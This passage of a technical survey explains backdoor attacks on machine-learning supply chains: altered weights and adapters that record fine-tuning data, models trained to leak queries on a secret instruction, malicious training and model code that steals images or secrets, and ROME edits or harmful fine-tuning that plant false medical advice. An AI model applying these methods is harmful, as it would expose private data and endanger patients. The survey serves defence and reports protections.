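The alteration also made the image model less accurate. Making room for the recording units meant removing four of its twelve processing blocks and part of its internal representation. After fine-tuning on Caltech 101, test accuracy was 95.0% for the original model, 91.3% for the trimmed model without recording units, and 82.6% for the altered one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting from a larger model. A customer who also fine-tuned a trusted model might notice the gap, but one who tried only the altered model could easily take 82.6% for a normal result.

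### What the attacker needs to know and to see

The attacker needs full control of the weights before release and a rough idea of the customer's data, which a similar public dataset can provide. They can target particular images by copying a picture into a unit's weights, since that unit then tends to record training images that resemble the picture. If the released model is a finished classifier, including the last layer, the attacker can also make a recording unit more likely to cause a wrong answer and close. This helps most on tasks with few categories.

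Recovering data from the fine-tuned transformers required white-box access, which the attacker would have if, for example, the customer published the model. For the small network, Feng and Tramèr also recovered an image with black-box access, using fewer than 10,000 queries. They varied one input number at a time to find where a unit switched on, which revealed the unit's weights and so the image stored in them. This method works only if the attacker can enter arbitrary numbers, and Feng and Tramèr demonstrated it only on simple models.

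Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data is much easier. The attacker sets one unit to respond strongly only to that record. If the model's output for the record changes substantially during fine-tuning, the record was in the data. Without any protection, the attacker can achieve perfect membership inference just by querying the model.

### Why a loose differential privacy guarantee fails

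DP-SGD limits this attack by capping each record's gradient and adding noise. Its privacy guarantee covers a worst case in which one record affects a weight that no other record affects, and the attacker sees every training step. In ordinary training, each record's influence is spread over many weights and overlaps with the influence of other records, and outsiders see only the final model. Experiments on ordinary models had found much less leakage than the guarantee allows. Many developers therefore treated a large ε as safe in practice, and Feng and Tramèr cite a production system with ε above 8.

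Altered weights can cause the worst case. If one unit responds only to the target record, nearly all of that record's capped gradient goes to a few weights the attacker has chosen, and apart from that, only noise changes those weights. Feng and Tramèr tested this on image classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with most or all of the earlier layers frozen.

If the cap is 1, the record shifts the attacker's measurement by 1 each time it comes up in training, and every training step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pass through the data took about 100 steps. After 156 passes, a record that was in the data has shifted the measurement by about 156. The noise partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 125. The table applies this arithmetic to the four guarantees tested in the paper when training only the last layer,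 alongside the paper's estimates of the leakage.

| Guaranteed ε | Passes through the data | Shift if the record is present | Standard deviation of the noise | Leakage reached, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 64% |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 52 | 73% |
| 5 | 69 | 69 | 83 | 72% |
| 8 | 156 | 156 | 125 | 72% |

The estimates in the last column assume that the record's gradient falls entirely on the chosen weights. In the experiments, at least 97% of it did, so the leakage is only slightly lower than estimated.

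At ε = 8, a leakage of 72% means that the most revealing results were about 300 times as likely with the record as without it, though such results are rare. If the record had an even chance of being in the data, an attacker using the measurement to guess whether it was included would be right about 73% of the time at ε = 8 and about 53% of the time at ε = 1. Still, the customer can no longer count on the actual leakage being far below the guaranteed limit.

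A tight guarantee still holds because its proof works for any starting weights, as *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) notes. The training code applies the cap and the noise after computing the gradient. The supplier can therefore choose which weights a record will affect, but cannot increase the record's total effect beyond the cap or remove the noise. The customer must use trusted training code, since code from the supplier could skip either step.

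Researchers had hoped to prove a better privacy guarantee against attackers who see only the finished model. Feng and Tramèr conclude that any such proof must assume the model contains no backdoor, and two other papers from 2024 support them. *It's Our Loss* constructs a worst-case loss function for which the existing guarantee cannot be improved, even if the developer releases only the final model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* reaches the same conclusion for an attacker who can insert a crafted gradient at every training step. Its results suggest that a better guarantee is possible against some weaker attackers.

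### Altering weights to strengthen membership inference

In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) chose a more modest, easier goal. Their attacker already has a list of records and wants to know which of them a customer used for fine-tuning. The attacker needs to query the fine-tuned model and receive the probabilities behind its answers, but doesn't need to see its weights.

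The attacker trains the model a little further before releasing it, instead of designing individual units, to widen the gap in loss between records that the customer uses and records that they do not. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the attacker raises the loss on the target records. Fine-tuning then lowers it sharply for targets in the customer's data and much less for the others. Language models needed the opposite approach, in which the attacker makes the model memorize all the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforces the targets in the customer's data, while the model gradually forgets the rest. In both cases, the attacker also trains on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

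The results below give the share of fine-tuning records the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of records not in the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Original weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images | CLIP | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet images | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented personal details | GPT-Neo-125M | 24.2% | 96.3% |
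| Personal details from a public privacy dataset | GPT-Neo-125M | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented patient records added to hospital notes | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The gains for language models are very large, though the tests made memorization easier than it might be in practice. With GPT-Neo, for example, each target record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The attack also exposed people who were not on the attacker's list, identifying 66.4% of similar but untargeted records in the public privacy dataset.

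A customer would have had little reason to suspect that the weights had been altered. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the altered CLIP was 74.79% accurate, compared with 74.95% for the original. GPT-Neo's loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was the same with either set of weights. The attack is therefore much harder to notice than Feng and Tramèr's, which lowered the image model's accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

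### Model size, optimizer, noise and long fine-tuning

Feng and Tramèr tested their method on classification tasks with models of roughly 100 million weights, and it required the customer to update those weights with plain gradient steps. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the size of each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients, mixing information from different steps. Even the first step loses information, because Adam moves every weight by about the same amount and keeps only the direction. In the example with x = (2, 5, 1), all three weights and the bias would fall by 0.1, and the division would return (1, 1, 1).

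Many developers also use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. Wen and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's success on the public privacy dataset from 87.4% to 32.6%, still far above the 2.0% for unaltered weights. Combining LoRA with a model stored at four bits per weight reduced the attack's success to 4.9%.

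Other common practices gave less protection. The attack's success rate was 72.5% when random noise was added to the model's internal representation of words during fine-tuning. It was 69.6% if the customer quantized the finished model to eight bits. Quantizing to four bits reduced the rate to 15.0% but also made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Showing users only the five most probable tokens reduced the rate to 44.8%. Long fine-tuning did not remove the alteration, and the success rate was still high after 20,000 steps.

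Wen and colleagues tested language models with up to 2.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Among these, larger models were generally more vulnerable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that nobody has yet verified whether the attack carries over to models larger than those tested.

Attacks on unaltered models have also improved, so tampering may now help attackers less than it did in 2024. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that detected 82.6% of the records used to fully fine-tune an unaltered GPT-2 on news articles, but only 1.5% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA. Tampering may therefore help attackers most against customers who use LoRA, since their models would otherwise leak very little.

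### Altered adapters in federated fine-tuning

Work from 2026 has overcome several of these limits, in a setting that gives the attacker more control. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals or companies that fine-tune a shared language model through a central server. Each participant trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the main model stays frozen. The server, which is malicious in this attack, supplies the adapter.

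The altered adapter assigns each training example to a different unit. Each unit responds only to inputs within a narrow band, whereas an ordinary unit responds to anything above its threshold. Together, the bands cover the range of likely inputs. If a unit receives only one example during the whole training run, Adam has no earlier gradients to mix with that example's gradient. Adam still discards the sizes of the changes, but the pattern of their directions is often enough to identify each word, or one with a similar meaning.

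Shi and colleagues tested four language models on news articles, general and medical questions, and math problems. One of ten participants was the victim, with 800 training examples, and the adapter had 2,000 recording units. They recovered between 59% and 80% of the victim's examples in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and optimizer, and 53% in the other. The recovered text was nearly exact with plain gradient steps and rougher with AdamW. For example, a passage about Beyoncé taking a break from music became "Beyoncy announced several hiatus beside hers music career", but the date and the places she visited were still correct.

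Federated systems often use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of all the participants' changes. The malicious server gets around this by giving everyone except the victim an adapter whose recording units almost never activate. The recording units' part of the sum then comes almost entirely from the victim.

The adapter had little effect on the model's normal work. In one comparison, GPT-2 sorted news articles with 84.7% accuracy without the attack and 84.5% with it. Shi and colleagues designed the adapter's output to cancel out when the model next rescales its internal numbers. The cancellation cannot be perfect, because if a unit's output had no effect on the loss, g would be zero and the unit would record nothing.

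The attack works when the main model uses LoRA, including on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, but the altered adapter must be a larger, full adapter. Its success also depends on how well the server can predict the data. When Shi and colleagues set up the units using general questions and attacked a set of medical questions, the share recovered with plain gradient steps fell to about 25%.

Random strings such as passwords and access keys may be harder to capture through weights alone, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. They instead put their attack in the program code that comes with many models.

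### How customers can protect themselves

Shi and colleagues' adapter is fairly easy to recognize on inspection because many of its rows of weights are identical, its biases are unusual, and its units respond in a nonstandard way. Shi and colleagues recommend screening adapters for such signs and checking where the adapters came from. An attacker could try to disguise the pattern. Shi and colleagues expect this would make the attack less effective, but they did not test it. Wen and colleagues' alteration would be harder to find by such screening because it comes from ordinary training and adds no unusual structure.

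Customers can also limit what an attacker sees after fine-tuning. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private stops an attacker from reading recorded examples directly from a transformer. The attacker can still attempt membership inference through queries, though this is harder if the service withholds probabilities.

Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, or file fingerprints, for their models, and that users insist on them. Checksums would expose an attacker who downloads a well-known model, alters it and uploads it again under a similar name. They would not help if the original developer altered the model. A customer who cannot rule that out can still use their own training code to fine-tune with differential privacy at a small ε, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

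## Language models prepared to repeat private fine-tuning data

Feng and Tramèr's attacker had to see a transformer's fine-tuned weights to recover whole training examples from it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered whole examples with black-box access in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025). They trained open-weight language models so that, after a customer fine-tuned one and put it online, a secret instruction made it repeat the customer's training data.

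Fine-tuning data for a chat model usually consists of queries, such as customers' questions, each paired with the response the model should give. The attack targets the queries, which may contain private details and are often the hardest part of a dataset to replace, since anyone with good queries can get responses from another strong model.

### Teaching a model to repeat its training queries

The supplier already has its own queries and responses for teaching the model to follow instructions. It adds examples whose prompt, the secret instruction, asks for a training query beginning with a certain word. The response is a real query from the set that begins with that word. If no query in the set does, the model learns to reply that it has seen none. These refusals later help the attacker discard wrong guesses about how the customer's queries begin.

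The opening word of a query is easy to guess because a few words begin most queries. Zhang and colleagues found only 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset.

They taught the habit in two ways. The first was supervised training, the ordinary gradient steps, on about 4,400 examples of copying and 400 of refusing. The second added reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score compares an attempt with the real query that matches it for longest from the first word:

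score = 2 × length of the matching opening ÷ (length of the query + length of the attempt)

An exact copy scores 1. If both texts are ten tokens long and only the first six tokens match, the score is 12/20, or 0.6.

### Why fine-tuning does not remove the habit

Fine-tuning software often computes the loss on the query as well as the response, so the model learns to predict the customer's queries even though it only needs to answer them. Computing the loss on both was the default in TRL, the widely used Hugging Face library that the team worked with. An ordinary chat model has little opportunity to reveal what it learned about the queries, because the user writes the queries and the model writes the replies.

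The supplier trains the model to respond to the secret instruction with whatever user queries it has learned to predict. Fine-tuning on the customer's data changes those predictions, so the model then outputs the customer's queries instead of the supplier's.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by looking at which word followed "Please". The fine-tuned model had learned to assign a probability of 30% to "give" and 16% to "provide" in queries. When it answered the secret instruction, it produced these words 32% and 17% of the time. A model without the supplier's preparation produced "give" 42% of the time, and its second most common word was "tell". The preparation also reduced the KL divergence between the answers and the expected queries from 0.61 to 0.11, where zero means the distributions are identical.

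The secret instruction looks very different from the customer's data, so fine-tuning does little to change how the model responds to it. Longer fine-tuning made the model's copies of the data more accurate, up to about the seventh or eighth pass. LoRA weakened the attack slightly on one model and hardly at all on another, and 8-bit quantization did not weaken it. Adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests made one model refuse the secret instruction more often, but asking again got around this.

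In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data, which activates hidden behavior.

### How much the attack recovers

The team tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with 3 to 32 billion weights each. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions, and separately on 5,000 from a collection that mixes financial and general questions. Almost none of these queries appeared in the supplier's data.

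In the realistic test, the attacker guessed the queries' opening words from public datasets and collected 2,000 outputs for each word that seemed genuine. At best, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. In the ideal test, the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, and recovered 94.9% from Qwen2.5-32B.

Larger models leaked more. The table gives the score defined above, as a percentage, for the best of ten outputs per opening word on Dolly.

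| Model | No preparation | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0 | 81.3 | Not tested |

Reinforcement learning usually helped. With Llama3.1-8B, it improved copying from the financial data but worsened copying from Dolly. Neither method noticeably harmed the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% with and without the preparation.

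The realistic test still gave the attacker advantages. The public list of opening words came partly from Dolly itself, and the attacker could draw 2,000 outputs for each of 50 words, or 100,000 outputs in all, to recover 5,000 queries. Many of the outputs are also made up. Outputs that recur are more likely to be genuine, but an attacker cannot be certain of any one of them.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) recovered far less in a later study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, when they repeated the attack on four models to compare it with their own. It recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of math and coding questions nearly word for word, and 1.0% to 5.7% of queries from the financial collection. In half of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the prepared model leaked less than an unprepared one.

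Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three passes instead of five and collected far fewer outputs. Their math and coding questions averaged 64 and 170 tokens, compared with 12 for the financial collection. In a test of their own attack, collecting ten times as many outputs raised the share recovered from 6.5% to 19.3%. The 76.3% figure is therefore best read as what a persistent attacker can get from short queries under favorable conditions.

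### Defenses against a prepared model

A suspicious customer could ask the model for its training queries. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a request worded differently from the secret instruction. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B revealed 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% for an unprepared model, and a difference that large would be a clear warning. But when the secret instruction was a nonsense phrase, the customer's request recovered only 6.2%, while the attacker could still recover 35.9%.

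Adding noise with DP-SGD stopped the copying almost completely but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With DP-SGD, the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 math problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% on a separate test, even at an ε of 100. Training also needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Differential privacy is hard to apply to a dataset this small because each example makes up a large share of the training data.

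The most practical defense is for the customer to compute the loss on the responses alone, so that training does little to make the model memorize the queries. The paper reports this only in its appendix, as evidence of how the attack works. The change reduced the best-of-ten score for Qwen2.5-7B from 63.5 to 14.3, lower than the score for an unprepared model with ordinary fine-tuning. The model can still memorize private details in the responses.

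Furukawa and Oprea found that this defense, computing the loss on responses alone, also reduces leakage in a different attack, without ending it. Their attacker has no control over the original model and only contributes examples to a company that collects training data from its users. With 50 crafted examples among about 5,000 honest ones, the share of other people's questions recovered from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. In another model, with 100 crafted examples, the defense cut the share recovered from 6.5% to 1.7%. The best filter they tested caught only 39% of the crafted examples in a set that contained 100.

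### GradLock: training code that copies images into weights

In two other studies from 2026, the attacker tampers with code instead of preparing the weights. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes GradLock, an attack hidden in a toolkit for training image models. When training starts, the toolkit scales down the pixel values of some private images and copies them into weights near the model's output. It then blocks gradient steps from changing those weights, and the rest of the model learns to work around them.

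The attacker needs white-box access to the finished model. The attacker knows which weights hold the images and how much the toolkit scaled them down, and so can read out the images in under a second.

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrities' faces, using five types of model. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals. With the default settings, the attack could store about 146 images of 64 by 64 pixels and reduced accuracy by 0.2%. Leaking 146 faces or medical scans would be a serious breach, even though that is a small part of most datasets.

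Older methods hide data in the last few bits of each weight, so even slight rounding destroys it. GradLock stores images in the main value of the weights. The images stayed recognizable after 8-bit quantization and after the team removed 30% of the weights, though they lost some color. Another 20 passes of fine-tuning added visible noise. The team judged these results from sample images.

They also argue that the altered weights are hard to distinguish statistically from normal ones. But in their own results, the spread of the weights in models trained on everyday objects fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106, which could make the tampering easier to detect. A customer could also reorder the model's internal units before release, which can move the images from where the attacker expects them without changing the model's answers.

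To see whether people would notice the malicious code, Kim and colleagues gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software engineering students as part of a course project. The students had to train a model to recognize a particular person, and their grades depended mainly on its performance. The code was in a helper file, inside a function that appeared to set the model's starting weights.

Five students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code, and one (3.3%) found the malicious part with help from an AI code reviewer. The paper also reports that 93.3% ran the code without examining or changing it, which can't be quite right if five tried to inspect it. The appendix gives the same percentage for students who submitted the trained model. Either way, very few noticed the malicious code, but the students knew little about deep learning and had good reason to trust code from their own course, so experienced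 engineers might do better.

### Model code that collects secrets during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues at Nanjing University hid their attack on passwords and access keys in a model's program code, which defines how the weights fit together and runs whenever someone loads or trains the model. They found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. They also cite a survey that counted more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically on five platforms, none of which isolates that code from the rest of the user's system.

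During fine-tuning, the malicious code searches the training data for patterns typical of secrets, such as the format of a phone number. It gives each secret an identifier and trains the model to output the secret when someone enters that identifier. Because a secret may appear only once in the data, the code repeats this extra training many times. It also leaves the extra loss out of the loss figure the customer sees.

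After the customer puts the model online, the attacker enters the identifiers one by one. Each answer includes a check code calculated from the secret, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up. Recovering about 850 secrets would take fewer than 900 queries, compared with the 100,000 outputs in Zhang and colleagues' test.

The team planted invented secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on each. They recovered 98.4% of the secrets from programming data, 99.1% from emails and all from medical conversations. The model's performance on its normal task fell by no more than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of the secrets, because a random key has no ordinary language pattern for the model to follow.

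A model can store only a limited amount this way. When secrets made up 0.82% of the text in the medical dataset, instead of the usual 0.37%, the success rate fell to 17% for the 3-billion-weight model and 47% for an 8-billion-weight model.

Four security scanners raised no alerts. Li and colleagues also ran 30 reviews with two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none identified the theft. In the review that the paper reproduces, the AI rated the code's unusual handling of gradients a high risk but treated it as a threat to training quality. The instructions asked for a general safety review and did not mention backdoors, so a more specific request might have worked better.

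### What each attacker must control

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Access needed afterward | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The weights before fine-tuning | Black-box | Many of the training queries |
| GradLock | The training toolkit | White-box | About 146 images |
| Li and colleagues | The code supplied with the model | Black-box | Nearly all secrets in formats the code can recognize |

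The three papers report only laboratory demonstrations. A well-known developer would risk its reputation by preparing a model to steal data, but an unknown uploader offering a modified version of a popular model has much less to lose. The uploader must still find the customer's finished model. Zhang and colleagues showed that a second hidden behavior, a fixed reply to a meaningless phrase, can identify it.

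GradLock works only if the customer hands over or publishes the finished weights, which many companies never do. It is more of a threat in secure research facilities, where staff check the files that leave but may approve a trained model without suspecting that it contains patient scans. Li and colleagues' attack seems the most plausible for a company running a chatbot, because it needs only black-box access and exploits something developers routinely do.

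### How organizations can protect fine-tuning data

Keeping the training computer offline does not stop any of these attacks, because the data leaves in the finished model. The best protection is to remove secrets before training. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible, because their search rules found about 99% of the sensitive items in real company emails, and most of what the rules flagged was genuine. A company could run similar rules on its own data, but they miss secrets in unfamiliar formats, so it is also wise to replace any passwords or keys that may have been in the data.

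Organizations should get weights from the original developer and choose models that run on standard, widely reviewed code. Li and colleagues recommend turning off the setting that lets a model run its own code. If a model needs that setting, someone should trace what the code does with the training data and gradients, because automated scans are not enough. The size of each layer's changes during training may also reveal the attack, although the team did not test this.

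The training script should also come from a trusted source, and should compute the loss on responses alone where the task allows. In Li and colleagues' tests, differential privacy at ε = 4 reduced the recovery of secrets to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malicious model code could switch off differential privacy. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against GradLock, which copies images directly instead of learning them through gradients.

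Output filters are a weaker last line of defense. Llama Guard, a filter designed to catch harmful content, let through 23% of the stolen secrets when they were in plain text and 94% when the attackers disguised them. A filter that compares each reply with the fine-tuning data would catch word-for-word copies better but would also miss disguised ones. Query limits would seriously slow Zhang and colleagues' attack. They would do less against Li and colleagues' attack, though its long series of similarly structured requests should look suspicious to anyone checking the logs.

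## False medical facts written into a language model

Altering a model's weights can also put false information into it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a language model's weights to insert incorrect biomedical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 of them. An attacker needs very little data for each false fact. They warn that an altered model could state double the maximum safe dose of acetaminophen, or recommend aspirin for all children, although aspirin can cause a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children who have had flu or chickenpox.

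### How one layer stores a fact

The editing method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who studied where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence about a subject and added noise to the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely. Then they restored the model's original internal values at one place at a time. Across 1,000 statements, restoring the most effective place in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered nearly half of the lost probability on average.

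The parts mainly responsible were the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each contains two grids of weights, or matrices. The first helps turn the subject into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value, v, which carries what the model has learned about the subject:

Wk = v

To change a fact, the attacker leaves the key alone and makes W return a different value for it. The attacker first runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the resulting keys. Gradient steps then find a new value, v*, that makes the model complete the sentence with the false answer. So far no weights have changed. The last step replaces W with

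W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v* − Wk is the gap between the value the attacker wants and the one the model now produces. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The product has rank one, so Meng and colleagues called the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Including it protects other facts because it shifts the change away from patterns that many keys share.

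For an example with two numbers, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1, 0), so the model returns (1, 0) before the edit, and the attacker wants (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying it by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the divisor is 1. Adding this matrix to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which turns any input (a, b) into (0, a + b).

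The edited matrix therefore returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as the attacker wanted. It still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), because that key is perpendicular to k. If a key partly overlaps with k, its output changes partly. For example, the key (0.6, 0.8) used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4). This overlap helps the false fact appear when a user rewords the question, since the subject's key stays similar. It can also disturb facts about other subjects with similar keys.

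Han and colleagues use the same formula but define C as kkᵀ, built only from the key they are editing. In the example, that matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). C⁻¹ does not exist for this matrix, so the update cannot be computed as printed. Meng and colleagues build C from many keys, and *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports a sample of 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. The discrepancy is probably a notation error, since Han and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues for the solution.

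The figure of 1.1% matches the size of a single matrix, W. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) gives W's dimensions as 16,384 by 4,096 in GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6.05 billion weights. That is about 67 million weights, or 1.1% of the model. Just 20,480 numbers, one column and one row, determine the whole change to W.

### What Han and colleagues measured

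Han and colleagues tested GPT-J, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical text. They used GPT-4o to write the false facts and 5,125 test prompts covering 928 topics. A doctor with 12 years of experience checked 50 of the entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

The team measured whether the model produced the false answer to the original prompt, whether it did so when they reworded the prompt, whether the falsehood affected related content, and whether answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. The first score is the share of the false answer's tokens that the model predicted correctly. On all four measures, the rank-one edit did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the false statements.

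The 2023 version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, reports exact figures for GPT-J on 1,038 facts. Before the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterward, it did so in 99.7% of cases with the original prompts and 95.0% with reworded ones. The corresponding figures for three sizes of GPT-2 were at least 99.3% and 90.0%.

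This earlier measure is lenient. If the false answer has a probability of 6% and the true one 5%, the edit counts as a success, even though the model will usually say something else. The 2024 score can be high even when an edit fails. If the false answer is "8,000 mg per day" and the model still gives the correct "4,000 mg per day", most of the words match.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed how much such scoring can inflate results. Editing researchers often give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it generates each new one, and cut off its output at the correct length. When they instead let Llama-3-8B answer freely and used another model to judge the answers, the success rate of a ROME variant fell from 98.7% to 69.1% on everyday questions and from 86.5% to 57.0% on reworded ones. These edits corrected the model's mistakes instead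 of adding false medical facts, but the same problem probably inflates results for both. A 69% success rate would still be useful to an attacker, who could test each edit before releasing the model.

### How far the false fact spreads

In the 2023 study, the researchers also asked the edited models open-ended questions about each subject. In about 80% of cases, GPT-J's text was closer in meaning to the false statement than it had been before the edit. Random variation between answers could alone produce a figure near 50%. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

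Han and colleagues' sample conversations suggest that the model absorbs the false fact only shallowly, although they conclude that it absorbs the fact thoroughly and can reason with it. After GPT-J was edited to say that ramipril treats low blood pressure (it treats high blood pressure), the model recommended the drug for low blood pressure and in the next sentence referred to its "hypotensive effects", meaning that it lowers blood pressure. After another edit, to say that mosquitoes spread Rocky Mountain spotted fever (ticks do), the model named mosquito bites as the main sign of the disease. A patient might miss such contradictions, though a doctor would notice them, and newer models write more coherently than GPT-J.

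For a test closer to real use, the team wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited Llama-3 8B answered differently from the original model 36.0% of the time, including any changes from wrong to right answers. This rate is far below the near-perfect results on simple prompts, perhaps because exam questions require several steps of reasoning.

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine. They used ROME to insert false facts into three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models gave the false answer to direct questions 87% to 99% of the time and carried it over to closely related questions 54% to 58% of the time. When a question required combining the false fact with others, the rate of answers consistent with the edit rose by only two to five percentage points, to between 18% and 24%.

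A false maximum dose would therefore do most damage when someone asks for the dose directly. It would be less likely to affect a treatment plan that the model works out in several steps. More capable models may use a false fact in multi-step reasoning more often. Mao and colleagues found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 carried false facts through multi-step questions far more often, but the researchers had put those facts in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

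### Why an average score misses the change

Han and colleagues relied largely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, as evidence that the edited models otherwise worked normally. GPT-J's perplexity was 7.82 both before and after the edits. Perplexity depends on the average loss over all the tokens in a text, so a narrow change barely affects it. If an edit raises the loss by 5 on ten tokens in a million-token text, the average loss rises by 0.00005, and perplexity rises from 7.82 to 7.8204.

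Exam scores have the same weakness. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the altered fact makes it get one of those wrong, its score drops from 80.0% to 79.9%. The choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. The test may also not cover the altered fact. If its 1,000 questions are chosen at random from 10,000 facts that matter to patients, there is a 90% chance that the altered one is not among them.

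Even a less precise edit can have little effect on a model's benchmark score. In Mao and colleagues' tests, ROME left only 41% to 50% of the answers to supposedly unrelated questions unchanged. But when they inserted misinformation into Llama-3-8B, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%.

The French company Mithril Security demonstrated the problem publicly in July 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its researchers used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The original and altered models' accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points on a standard benchmark for toxic language. The researchers deliberately chose a harmless false fact, but the same steps would have worked for a false drug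 dose.

A hospital could do better by checking individual facts. It could list the maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations and allergy warnings that matter most to its patients, ask the model about each in several ways, and investigate every wrong answer regardless of the average score. This would catch an edit to any fact on the list, though an attacker who knew the list could alter a fact that isn't on it.

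### Fine-tuning attacks on medical models

An attacker can also corrupt medical advice by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used summaries of 1,200 real hospital notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They trained models to advise against COVID-19 vaccination, to prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding, and to order unnecessary scans. They also tried a simpler attack, giving an unaltered model hidden instructions to do the same.

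| Model | Advice | Fine-tuned on clean examples | Fine-tuned on harmful examples | Hidden instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Recommends the vaccine | 100% | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 5.5% | 94.5% | 86.0% |

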